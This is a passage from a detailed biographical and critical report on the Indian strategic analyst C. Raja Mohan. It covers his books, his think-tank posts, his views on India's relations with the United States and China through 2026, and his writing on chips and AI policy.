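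In June 2020 Chinese and Indian troops fought hand to hand in the Himalayas, and twenty Indian soldiers died. Crabtree writes that Delhi then moved decisively to side with Washington. Raja Mohan had been right about the tipping point, but it was brought on by conflict in the mountains, where Bajpaee had said the trouble lay. *Samudra Manthan* was more accurate about geography. By 2020 the American, Japanese, Australian and Indian governments all used the term Indo-Pacific, and the four were meeting again as the Quad, which had lapsed after a first attempt in 2007. Raja Mohan says that the book explained the convergence behind the Quad. It explained the convergence between India and the United States, but a group that includes Japan and Australia looks more like Fabian's polygon.

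He co-edited two collections on related subjects. *Power Realignments in Asia* (2009), with Alyssa Ayres, deals with China, India and the United States. For *India's Naval Strategy and Asian Security*, Mohan and Mukherjee (2016) brought together Indian and foreign specialists to examine how the navy had moved from the margins of Indian strategy towards its centre. A recurring theme is the gap between what other countries wanted from the Indian navy and what Delhi was willing to do.

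### *Modi's World*

Raja Mohan thought that Narendra Modi, who became prime minister in May 2014, could close that gap. *Modi's World: Expanding India's Sphere of Influence* (2015) collects his *Indian Express* columns from September 2013 to March 2015, which cover the last months of Manmohan Singh's government and the first months of Modi's.

Singh had depended on coalition partners and on Congress party leaders who were wary of the United States. Raja Mohan argued that Modi had far more freedom to act, because the BJP had just won the first single-party majority in thirty years. He also saw in him a "Gujarati pragmatism", named after Modi's home state, that judged relations with other countries by what India got out of them. Modi set aside a personal reason to be cool towards Washington, which had refused him a visa in 2005 over the anti-Muslim violence in Gujarat three years earlier.

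In *A New Manual for Diplomats* (2015), a column on Modi's first year in office, Raja Mohan wrote that Modi had moved quickly to settle disputes with Barack Obama over food subsidies and nuclear liability, and had revived defence cooperation. Modi wanted security ties with America and economic ties with China, and unlike Singh's government he did not think about the two in terms of non-alignment. He also spoke of India as a "leading power", which would help build and maintain the world's rules instead of merely limiting what stronger states could do.

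This account gives Modi a great deal of weight, which is odd for a writer who compares the behaviour of states to Newton's laws. Verma (2017), in *Book Review*, found that the book mentions the international system fewer than five times. If politicians can delay a change that circumstances make necessary, Modi matters because he could stop resisting it. But then the structural forces Raja Mohan usually stresses cannot explain when the change came.

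Two years on, Verma found the book's predictions "very close to the mark". Modi had stood firm on the Chinese border, signed a long-delayed logistics agreement with the United States in 2016, and failed to find a coherent policy on Pakistan. Some of these predictions were fairly safe, since the policies were already visible when the book came out. Verma also thought the book lacked academic rigour, as one might expect of collected columns. In *Outlook*'s *Getting The Snaps Right*, a former diplomat complained that the book has no article on Russia or Iran, and that Raja Mohan rejects "strategic autonomy" (the later name for keeping India free of alignments) without offering an overall strategy to replace it.

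### Foreign policy and democracy at home

Raja Mohan had some criticisms of the new government. In *Held Back by Hindutva* (2014) he wrote that Modi's international ambitions for India conflicted with the "deeply divisive religious agenda" of the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS), the Hindu nationalist organisation from which the BJP grew. He warned that these forces could wreck Modi's programme unless Modi checked them. In May 2015 he repeated the warning and also criticised the crackdown on liberal civil society groups. Verma lists the rise of Hindu extremism among the developments Raja Mohan foresaw.

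By 2022 he sounded more relaxed. Crabtree asked him about Western anxiety that Modi was turning India into more of a Hindu majority state. He agreed that there were "major concerns", but said that much of the talk about the end of Indian democracy was "simply off the mark". He argued that no party could override India's diversity of religion, language, caste and region, and that state elections had shown Hindu nationalism alone could not win the whole country. He expected this to push politicians back towards coalitions and the centre in time. He borrowed a line from Bill Clinton's first inaugural address to say that there was nothing wrong with the country that could not be fixed by what was right with it. He also thought that the West had too much at stake in India to abandon Modi.

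The 2024 general election gave this argument some support, because the BJP lost its majority and needed allies to stay in office. But elections are only part of the concern, since a coalition government can still put pressure on courts, newspapers and minorities between elections.

Critics in The Wire have attacked the strategic community as a whole for its relative silence on India's decline, calling it a professional failure in people whose job is to understand national power. The charge does not quite fit Raja Mohan, who had spoken up in 2014. The Wire's *As India Hurtles Towards a Terrifying Endgame* makes a sharper charge that fits him better, accusing foreign policy commentators of offering lip service, at best, to democracy and pluralism, and only "for geostrategic ends". His columns of 2014 and 2015 objected to extremism largely because it would harm India's standing and Modi's diplomacy.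 A realist might answer that this argument was the most likely to move the government, but it would be weak if the West was going to overlook the problem, as he later predicted.

### Carnegie India

In January 2016 the Carnegie Endowment announced that Raja Mohan would be the founding director of Carnegie India, its sixth international centre, alongside those in Beijing, Beirut, Brussels, Moscow and Washington. When *Samudra Manthan* came out in 2012, he held a nonresident post at Carnegie. Crabtree's interview mistakenly describes him as leading Carnegie India at that time, before the office existed.

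In March 2016, between the announcement and the opening, France made him a knight of the Legion of Honour. Knight is the lowest of the five ranks in the Legion, which is France's highest order.

The centre opened in New Delhi on 6 April 2016 with remarks by Raja Mohan's JNU contemporary S. Jaishankar, then foreign secretary. Modi received Carnegie's president and trustees and welcomed the project, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Launch of Carnegie India* (2016). Indian experts were to staff the centre and work on economic reform, foreign and security policy, and technology. Carnegie also wanted it to bring on younger Indian scholars.

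A "Founders Committee" of Indian and international donors funded the centre. Its chairmen were Naresh Chandra, a former Indian ambassador to Washington, and Frank Wisner, a former American ambassador to Delhi. In a 2017 investigation of the centre for The Wire, Sarkar named several of the Indian donors, including Tata Sons, the telecoms magnate Sunil Mittal and the biotechnology entrepreneur Kiran Mazumdar-Shaw. Mittal said at the launch that bringing Carnegie to Delhi had been his personal mission.

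Sarkar asked whether such a centre could be independent. Jessica Mathews, while president of Carnegie, had defended its expansion abroad as the best way to advance core American interests. Tata and the American arms maker Lockheed Martin both gave money to the parent organisation, and in 2017 they were jointly offering to build F-16 fighters for the Indian air force. Ashley Tellis, who held a chair at Carnegie named after Tata, had argued for American fighters. Tellis replied that he had reached his conclusions years before either company donated. Carnegie India said it had received nothing directly from Lockheed and that Carnegie's scholars never submitted work to donors for approval.

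Raja Mohan could offer much the same defence. He had argued for closer ties with Washington since at least 2003, so nobody needed to pay him to change his mind. But donors can also affect a debate by giving a platform to people who already agree with them. Companies with business in both countries had an obvious interest in seeing his views promoted, and critics of those views had no comparable institute.

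The centre's most distinctive early programme was on technology. In August 2016 the centre published *India and the Artificial Intelligence Revolution* by Shashi Shekhar Vempati, a technology executive who later ran India's public broadcaster. Vempati (2016) argued that Indian consumers were far ahead of the Indian state in using artificial intelligence, mostly without noticing, through shopping sites and smartphone keyboards. The computing power behind these services was largely outside India, which put recent advances beyond the reach of many government laboratories. China was moving faster, and its search company Baidu had hired the Stanford researcher Andrew Ng and was building speech recognition for Mandarin. Vempati saw this work as a model for a country with as many languages as India.

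Vempati wanted the government to fund research, encourage data centres in India, use the technology to detect tax fraud, and treat it as critical to national security. Raja Mohan had been making the comparison with China about navies, and his centre was now extending it to computing.

In December the centre held its first Global Technology Summit, in Bengaluru, for company leaders, academics and technologists. Carnegie India's *2016 Global Technology Summit* (2016) records that the foreign ministry supported the event. The centre also set up a Technology Forum, backed by Indian technology leaders, to connect the industry with policymakers. These arrangements gave the centre access to officials and executives, but also made it harder to present it as an outsider to either group.

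### Director in Singapore

Raja Mohan stayed at Carnegie India for about two years. On 21 May 2018 he became director of ISAS, the South Asia institute at the National University of Singapore. He had been a visiting research professor there since 2012 and kept the research professorship while director. Business Standard's *Top Indian academic C Raja Mohan joins Singapore's think-tank as director* (2018) quotes the chairman, Gopinath Pillai, who wanted the institute to "further extend our imprint across South Asia" through research useful to policymakers.

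Carnegie India, in Delhi, presented Indian views to foreigners and foreign views to Indians, whereas ISAS studies the whole of South Asia from outside, for readers in Singapore who want to know how the region's politics will affect their trade and security. Under Raja Mohan, ISAS continued to publish short policy papers and hold seminars, online for much of the pandemic. He also kept writing his column for *The Indian Express*, so he still took part in the Indian debates that his institute was following.

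He told Crabtree that Indians who talk about Asia often do not engage with it much, and that his years in Singapore had given him "a full sense of the larger regional dynamic" and its links to policy in America, China and Europe. They also gave him the subject of his next book, India's role in Asian security. He left the directorship in December 2021, according to South Asian University, and moved back to Delhi.

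## Return to Delhi, a new book and present posts, 2022 to 2026

Back in Delhi, Raja Mohan opened an office for the Asia Society, as he had done for Carnegie in 2016. The society, an American institution founded to teach Americans about Asia, already had a centre in Mumbai. In July 2022 the Asia Society (2022) announced that its think tank, the Asia Society Policy Institute, would open an office in Delhi with Raja Mohan in charge as a senior fellow. His task was to explain India's strategic priorities and decisions to a wider audience.

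S. Jaishankar, by then foreign minister, launched the office on 29 August. Raja Mohan worked from the India International Centre with a research fellow and a research assistant, the only other staff the Asia Society lists. He ran the office for less than eighteen months. In January 2024 the Asia Society (2024) named Akshay Mathur, a specialist in trade and finance, as senior director, and Raja Mohan stayed on as a non-resident distinguished fellow.

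He wrote a great deal in these years. Mekong Review's *Mohan’s world* introduced him in early 2022 as perhaps best known for his weekly columns in *The Indian Express*, and he also became a columnist for the American magazine *Foreign Policy*. His ISAS profile lists some twenty short papers from 2022 alone, on subjects including Taiwan, NATO and the Commonwealth.

*Modi and Trump Are Aligned* (2025), which he wrote for *Foreign Policy* early in Donald Trump's second term, describes both leaders as practising "multialignment", in which a government makes separate deals with several powers and commits itself to none. Modi had moved India closer to the United States while keeping Russia as a partner and courting Europe. Raja Mohan thought Trump's disruption of older alliances gave India more reason to strengthen its ties with Washington. In August 2025 Trump imposed tariffs of up to 50 per cent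 on Indian goods.

### *India and the Rebalancing of Asia*

Raja Mohan's *India and the Rebalancing of Asia* (2025) came out the following month, on 23 September. It belongs to the Adelphi series, short policy books that the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London publishes with Routledge. He co-wrote an earlier book in the series, *Asia's New Geopolitics*, in 2021.

He begins with the distribution of power. China has risen faster than its neighbours and is now far ahead of India and Japan, its main regional competitors, in wealth and military strength. Eastern Eye's *India reclaims centre stage in Asian geopolitics, says expert* reports his remarks at the IISS's online launch: "It's more accurate to say Asia as a whole is rising," he said, "but not evenly". He argues that other Asian states reacted because China combined this lead with territorial claims and a "sense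 of entitlement to regional dominance".

India was slow to react. For years it quarrelled with China over their border while still hoping to build a "post-Western order" with it, an ambivalence that he says China's rise has forced India to give up. He pointed to the territorial disputes, a trade deficit of about $100 billion and China's growing influence among India's neighbours. The new book treats the tipping point he foresaw in *Samudra Manthan* as passed.

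India is too far behind China to restore the balance alone, so it needs partners, above all the United States. He does not expect India to become "a traditional ally like Japan or Australia". He said the question was whether India could help build coalitions that restrain a stronger state, not whether it could "match China alone". As an example of a weaker country doing this, he cited China, which once helped balance the Soviet Union.

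The example supports him on one point, since China in the 1970s was poor and had no alliance with Washington, yet tied down a large part of the Soviet army. But this worked to American advantage because Nixon had decided to court China, and a later president can reverse such a decision. The precedent is also an awkward one to offer the Americans, because they now want to balance China, the weaker partner they helped then.

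### The precedent of British India

Raja Mohan argues that India would be resuming an old role in Asian security. The three parts of the opening chapter cover India's position at the centre of Asia, its loss and its recovery. At the launch, he said that the British treated the Indian and Pacific Oceans as connected, and that Indian soldiers fought overseas in huge numbers in both world wars. After 1947 India withdrew from the region's security politics and turned to global causes and non-alignment. In the past decade it has returned, and the term "Indo-Pacific" reflects this by "putting the 'Indo' into the 'Pacific'".

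Providence's *The Impersonal Forces of Geography*, a review of the book, reads the history differently, arguing that strategists in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries neglected the connections between the subcontinent and East Asia. A more basic difficulty is that British India was a colony. Its army went to Mesopotamia and Malaya to serve an empire run from London, and Indians had little say in this. Participants at a seminar on the book answered this objection by saying that British India had its own policies and ideas and was a regional power in its own right, according to Carnegie India's summary, *Security Studies Seminar with C. Raja Mohan* (2026). Their answer has some merit, because officials in Calcutta and Delhi often disagreed with London about Persia, Tibet and the Gulf, but those officials were still British.

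Another difference from the present, more important for his argument, is that for most of the period China was weak and the Royal Navy controlled the sea. India could be at the centre of Asian security partly because no Asian power of China's present size opposed it. The precedent shows that India's position and population can support a large role in Asia, but it is not evidence that India can play that role against a much richer neighbour.

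### What India would have to change

Much of the argument therefore depends on what India does at home. The last full chapter discusses India as a balancer under ideological, economic, technological and military headings. According to *India and the Rebalancing of Asia* (2026), a notice from the Mumbai think tank Gateway House, he argues that India needs stronger armed forces, a livelier economy, more inventive diplomacy and domestic agreement to rise from a middle power to a great one. In *On Power and Order in Asia*, Sharma introduces an interview in which Raja Mohan insisted on judging the rebalancing by material results rather than rhetoric.

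India still falls short of that test. It stayed out of the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, the trade agreement among China, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and the countries of Southeast Asia. A country outside a region's main trade agreements has less to offer the smaller states it wants to win over, however good its navy. Raja Mohan accepts that this is a weakness.

Participants at the Carnegie India seminar on 9 April 2026, chaired by the historian Srinath Raghavan, discussed the same problem. They put China's economy at nearly five times the size of India's. They welcomed India's recent trade agreements with Britain, the European Union, Australia and others as a cautious opening. They thought India could keep up militarily only with both a coalition and quick reforms at home, and concluded that internal reform would matter more than geopolitical discourse.

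### The slump in relations with Washington

The most substantial review of the book, The Tribune's *‘India and the Rebalancing of Asia’ by C Raja Mohan*, appeared some months after publication. The reviewer, a distinguished fellow at the Observer Research Foundation, where Raja Mohan once worked, admired the book's historical grounding and credited him with a significant part in moving Indian debate from non-alignment towards realpolitik. But the reviewer thought him too optimistic, writing that India wants to be a balancer while its economy and defences lag far behind China's.

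The criticism is fair but less damaging than it sounds, because Raja Mohan starts from the same gap and argues that a weak state balances through coalitions. But a coalition depends on its strongest member's commitment, which leads to the reviewer's other complaint, that events had "somewhat overtaken" the book.

Even before the tariffs, Trump's involvement in the short conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 had revived an old Indian suspicion that Washington leans towards Pakistan. In *The future of American power runs through India*, Averre (2026) recalls that Trump then accused Delhi of helping to finance Russia's war in Ukraine by buying discounted Russian oil. Raja Mohan said at the launch that Russia's share of India's oil purchases had risen from two per cent to forty after 2022, and called this "pragmatism, not alignment". The *Tribune* reviewer described the result as a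 near collapse of relations with Washington. The reviewer also thought Trump had helped to reconcile India with China, and that India now looked less like the state that could swing the balance in the Indo-Pacific than "a reticent player in Trump's confusing global theatre".

Raja Mohan had partly anticipated the slump. The book has a section on Trump's second term, and its conclusion pairs an "assertive China" with a "disruptive America". At the launch he described Modi's handshakes with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin at a summit in China as "reminders to the West that India has options". He said a partnership with the United States would be best, but that without one, Japan, South Korea, India and Australia would have to do more on their own.

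That would be hard. The four economies together are roughly three-fifths the size of China's at 2025 exchange rates. Three of the four have defense treaties with the United States and have planned their armed forces around American help.

### His reply, and the evidence of 2026

According to The Tribune, Raja Mohan's recent writings advise India to avoid public arguments with Washington, keep working with the American security establishment, and be patient while hedging a little. He still holds that structural factors, such as a shared interest in preventing China from dominating Asia, bring India and the United States together and will probably continue to do so despite the quarrel over tariffs.

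He could soon point to some support, because the two governments had reached a trade deal by early 2026 and signed two technology agreements that February. In the same week as the signings, on 18 February, he gave the opening address at the book's Delhi launch. Shyam Saran, who was foreign secretary when India and the United States announced their nuclear plan in 2005, gave the keynote. According to *Trump, Xi, Modi and the Asian Balance* (India's World, 2026), a former ambassador to Washington and a retired army commander joined the panel, which discussed what more Delhi might have to do in an unpredictable world.

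Others have reached his conclusion independently. In *Why India Will Stick with America*, Rajagopalan and Rajagopalan (2026) observed in June that India had taken the Trump administration's treatment far more calmly than most people expected. In October Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, met Jaishankar in Mumbai and toured the Jamnagar oil refinery. Averre thought it odd that the United States was courting India after such an unsettled period.

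But relations between India and China have also improved. Sun (2026), in *China's Strategic Reassessment of India*, notes that many observers attribute this to the end of American "strategic altruism", the policy of helping India grow stronger without asking much in return. If they are right, how firmly India balances against China depends partly on American policy, and India's turn is less settled than the book suggests. At the IISS launch, however, Raja Mohan said that China had toned down its aggressive diplomacy but that its underlying conflicts with India and the United States were unlikely to disappear.

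Brahma Chellaney, his JNU contemporary, raises a more serious objection. In *The US and India have become regional rivals*, Chellaney (2026) argues that the relationship was under pressure well before Trump returned to office, because American policies in India's neighbourhood had disregarded Indian interests. Tariffs can be lifted quickly, but a lasting conflict over South Asia would be structural and would work against the shared interest in restraining China. Raja Mohan has long treated American dealings with Pakistan as an irritant outweighed by that shared interest, and the two men disagree mainly over whether the interest still outweighs it.

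His reply is also hard to disprove. Structural interests have no timetable, so a bad year, or three, can always count as a delay. The theory would be in real difficulty if Washington stopped wanting to balance China at all. He mentioned that possibility at the launch, when he said some people thought Trump might seek a "grand bargain" with Beijing.

His view changed somewhat between early 2025 and February 2026, mostly in tone. He was confident when Modi and Trump were getting on, talked about self-reliance when they were not, and by February was writing about a turning point.

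### Chips and artificial intelligence

The turning point he had in mind was technological. Munk Debates' speaker's note, *Dr. Raja Mohan*, lists the global governance of emerging technologies among his research subjects, a natural extension of his early work on reactors and arms control. In November 2016, while running Carnegie India, Raja Mohan (2016) wrote in *The Indian Express* that the "fourth industrial revolution" gave Modi new ways to deal with terrorism from Pakistan and with China's growing lead in conventional arms. He urged the government to talk more to technology hubs such as Bengaluru, which found Delhi difficult to engage with. In 2019, at ISAS, he co-wrote a working paper on China's digital expansion.

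He returned to the subject in February 2026, when Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit, the latest in a series of international meetings that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. Vision IAS's *Modi and Trump, in different ways, reshape global discourse on AI* (2026) summarises his *Indian Express* column on the summit for candidates in India's civil service examination. According to the summary, he says the earlier meetings focused on safety and guardrails, while Delhi emphasised spreading the technology quickly, especially in poorer countries, under voluntary commitments. He argues that rivalry among the United States, China and Russia makes binding rules hard to agree on. In his account, Modi and Trump both want to harness AI's disruptive power, and Modi is relying on Indian talent, investment by the big Indian business houses and partnership with American companies.

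The column also cites Japan in electronics and China in manufacturing as encouraging examples of latecomers that succeeded by acting boldly. Neither is quite a precedent for this plan, because India proposes to rely on American firms for much of what it lacks. Japan built up its electronics companies largely behind barriers to foreign ones, and China pressed foreign investors to hand over technology.

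Three days later ISAS published his fuller treatment, *India and the United States* (2026). It covers a bilateral partnership on artificial intelligence and India's entry into Pax Silica, an American-led coalition to secure the quartz, polysilicon and critical minerals that chipmakers need. Shortages in 2025 had shown how much the world relied on China to refine these materials. India gives the coalition another possible supplier and gains steadier access to American chips and models in return. He also cites Google's plan to spend $15 billion on a computing hub in Visakhapatnam, the city where he studied physics.

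Raja Mohan writes that the two countries increasingly depend on each other. India has engineers, data and a vast market, and no other partner can offer it computing power on the American scale. The dependence is lopsided, though, as his account of the chip rules shows. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration put India in a second tier of countries and capped its imports of the processors used to train large models. Trump's administration dropped the rule in May, before the caps took effect, and has since offered India closer cooperation, but the United States could still restore the limits.

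Nuclear trade followed a similar course, from a general restriction to an exception for India. Bharat Karnad's objection to relying on imported nuclear fuel applies at least as well to imported chips, which go out of date within a few years. Raja Mohan quotes an American official who described Pax Silica as a rejection of "weaponised dependency", meaning dependence on China. Six months earlier, Trump had used India's dependence on the American market to pressure it over Russian oil.

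Despite the labels in his biographical notes, these papers contain little about governance in the sense of rules for what the technology may do. He notes that Washington rejects treaties on the subject and that India continues its diplomacy on global rules while concentrating on its own capabilities, a focus he plainly approves of.

### Posts in 2026

Raja Mohan is a distinguished professor at the Motwani Jadeja Institute for American Studies, part of O.P. Jindal Global University. The author's note to his book gave this post in September 2025, and the undated profile at ISAS agrees. India’s World, a foreign policy magazine, listed him in February 2026 as chair of its editorial advisory board, contributing editor of *The Indian Express* and distinguished fellow at the Council for Strategic and Defence Research (CSDR) in Delhi. He also holds the council's Korea Foundation Chair on Asian Geopolitics,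 according to several undated notes, including one at IPS Journal. (ISAS has the council's name slightly wrong, with "Studies" for "Research".)

Sources differ on his position at ISAS. His book and IPS Journal call him a visiting research professor, but the institute's paper of 23 February 2026 calls him an honorary senior fellow. This report uses the second title because the paper is more recent and comes from his employer. Wikipedia is further out of date and still describes him as the institute's director.

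The September 2025 note lists him as a columnist for *Foreign Policy* and *The Indian Express*. ISAS adds that he heads the research advisory council of a separate Institute of South Asian Studies, at South Asian University in Delhi. He was still a fellow of the Asia Society when he recorded the Asia Inside Out podcast *Raja Mohan on Indian Foreign Policy and the Rebalancing of Asia*, shortly before the book appeared. Carnegie described him as a former nonresident senior fellow when he returned to discuss the book in April 2026.
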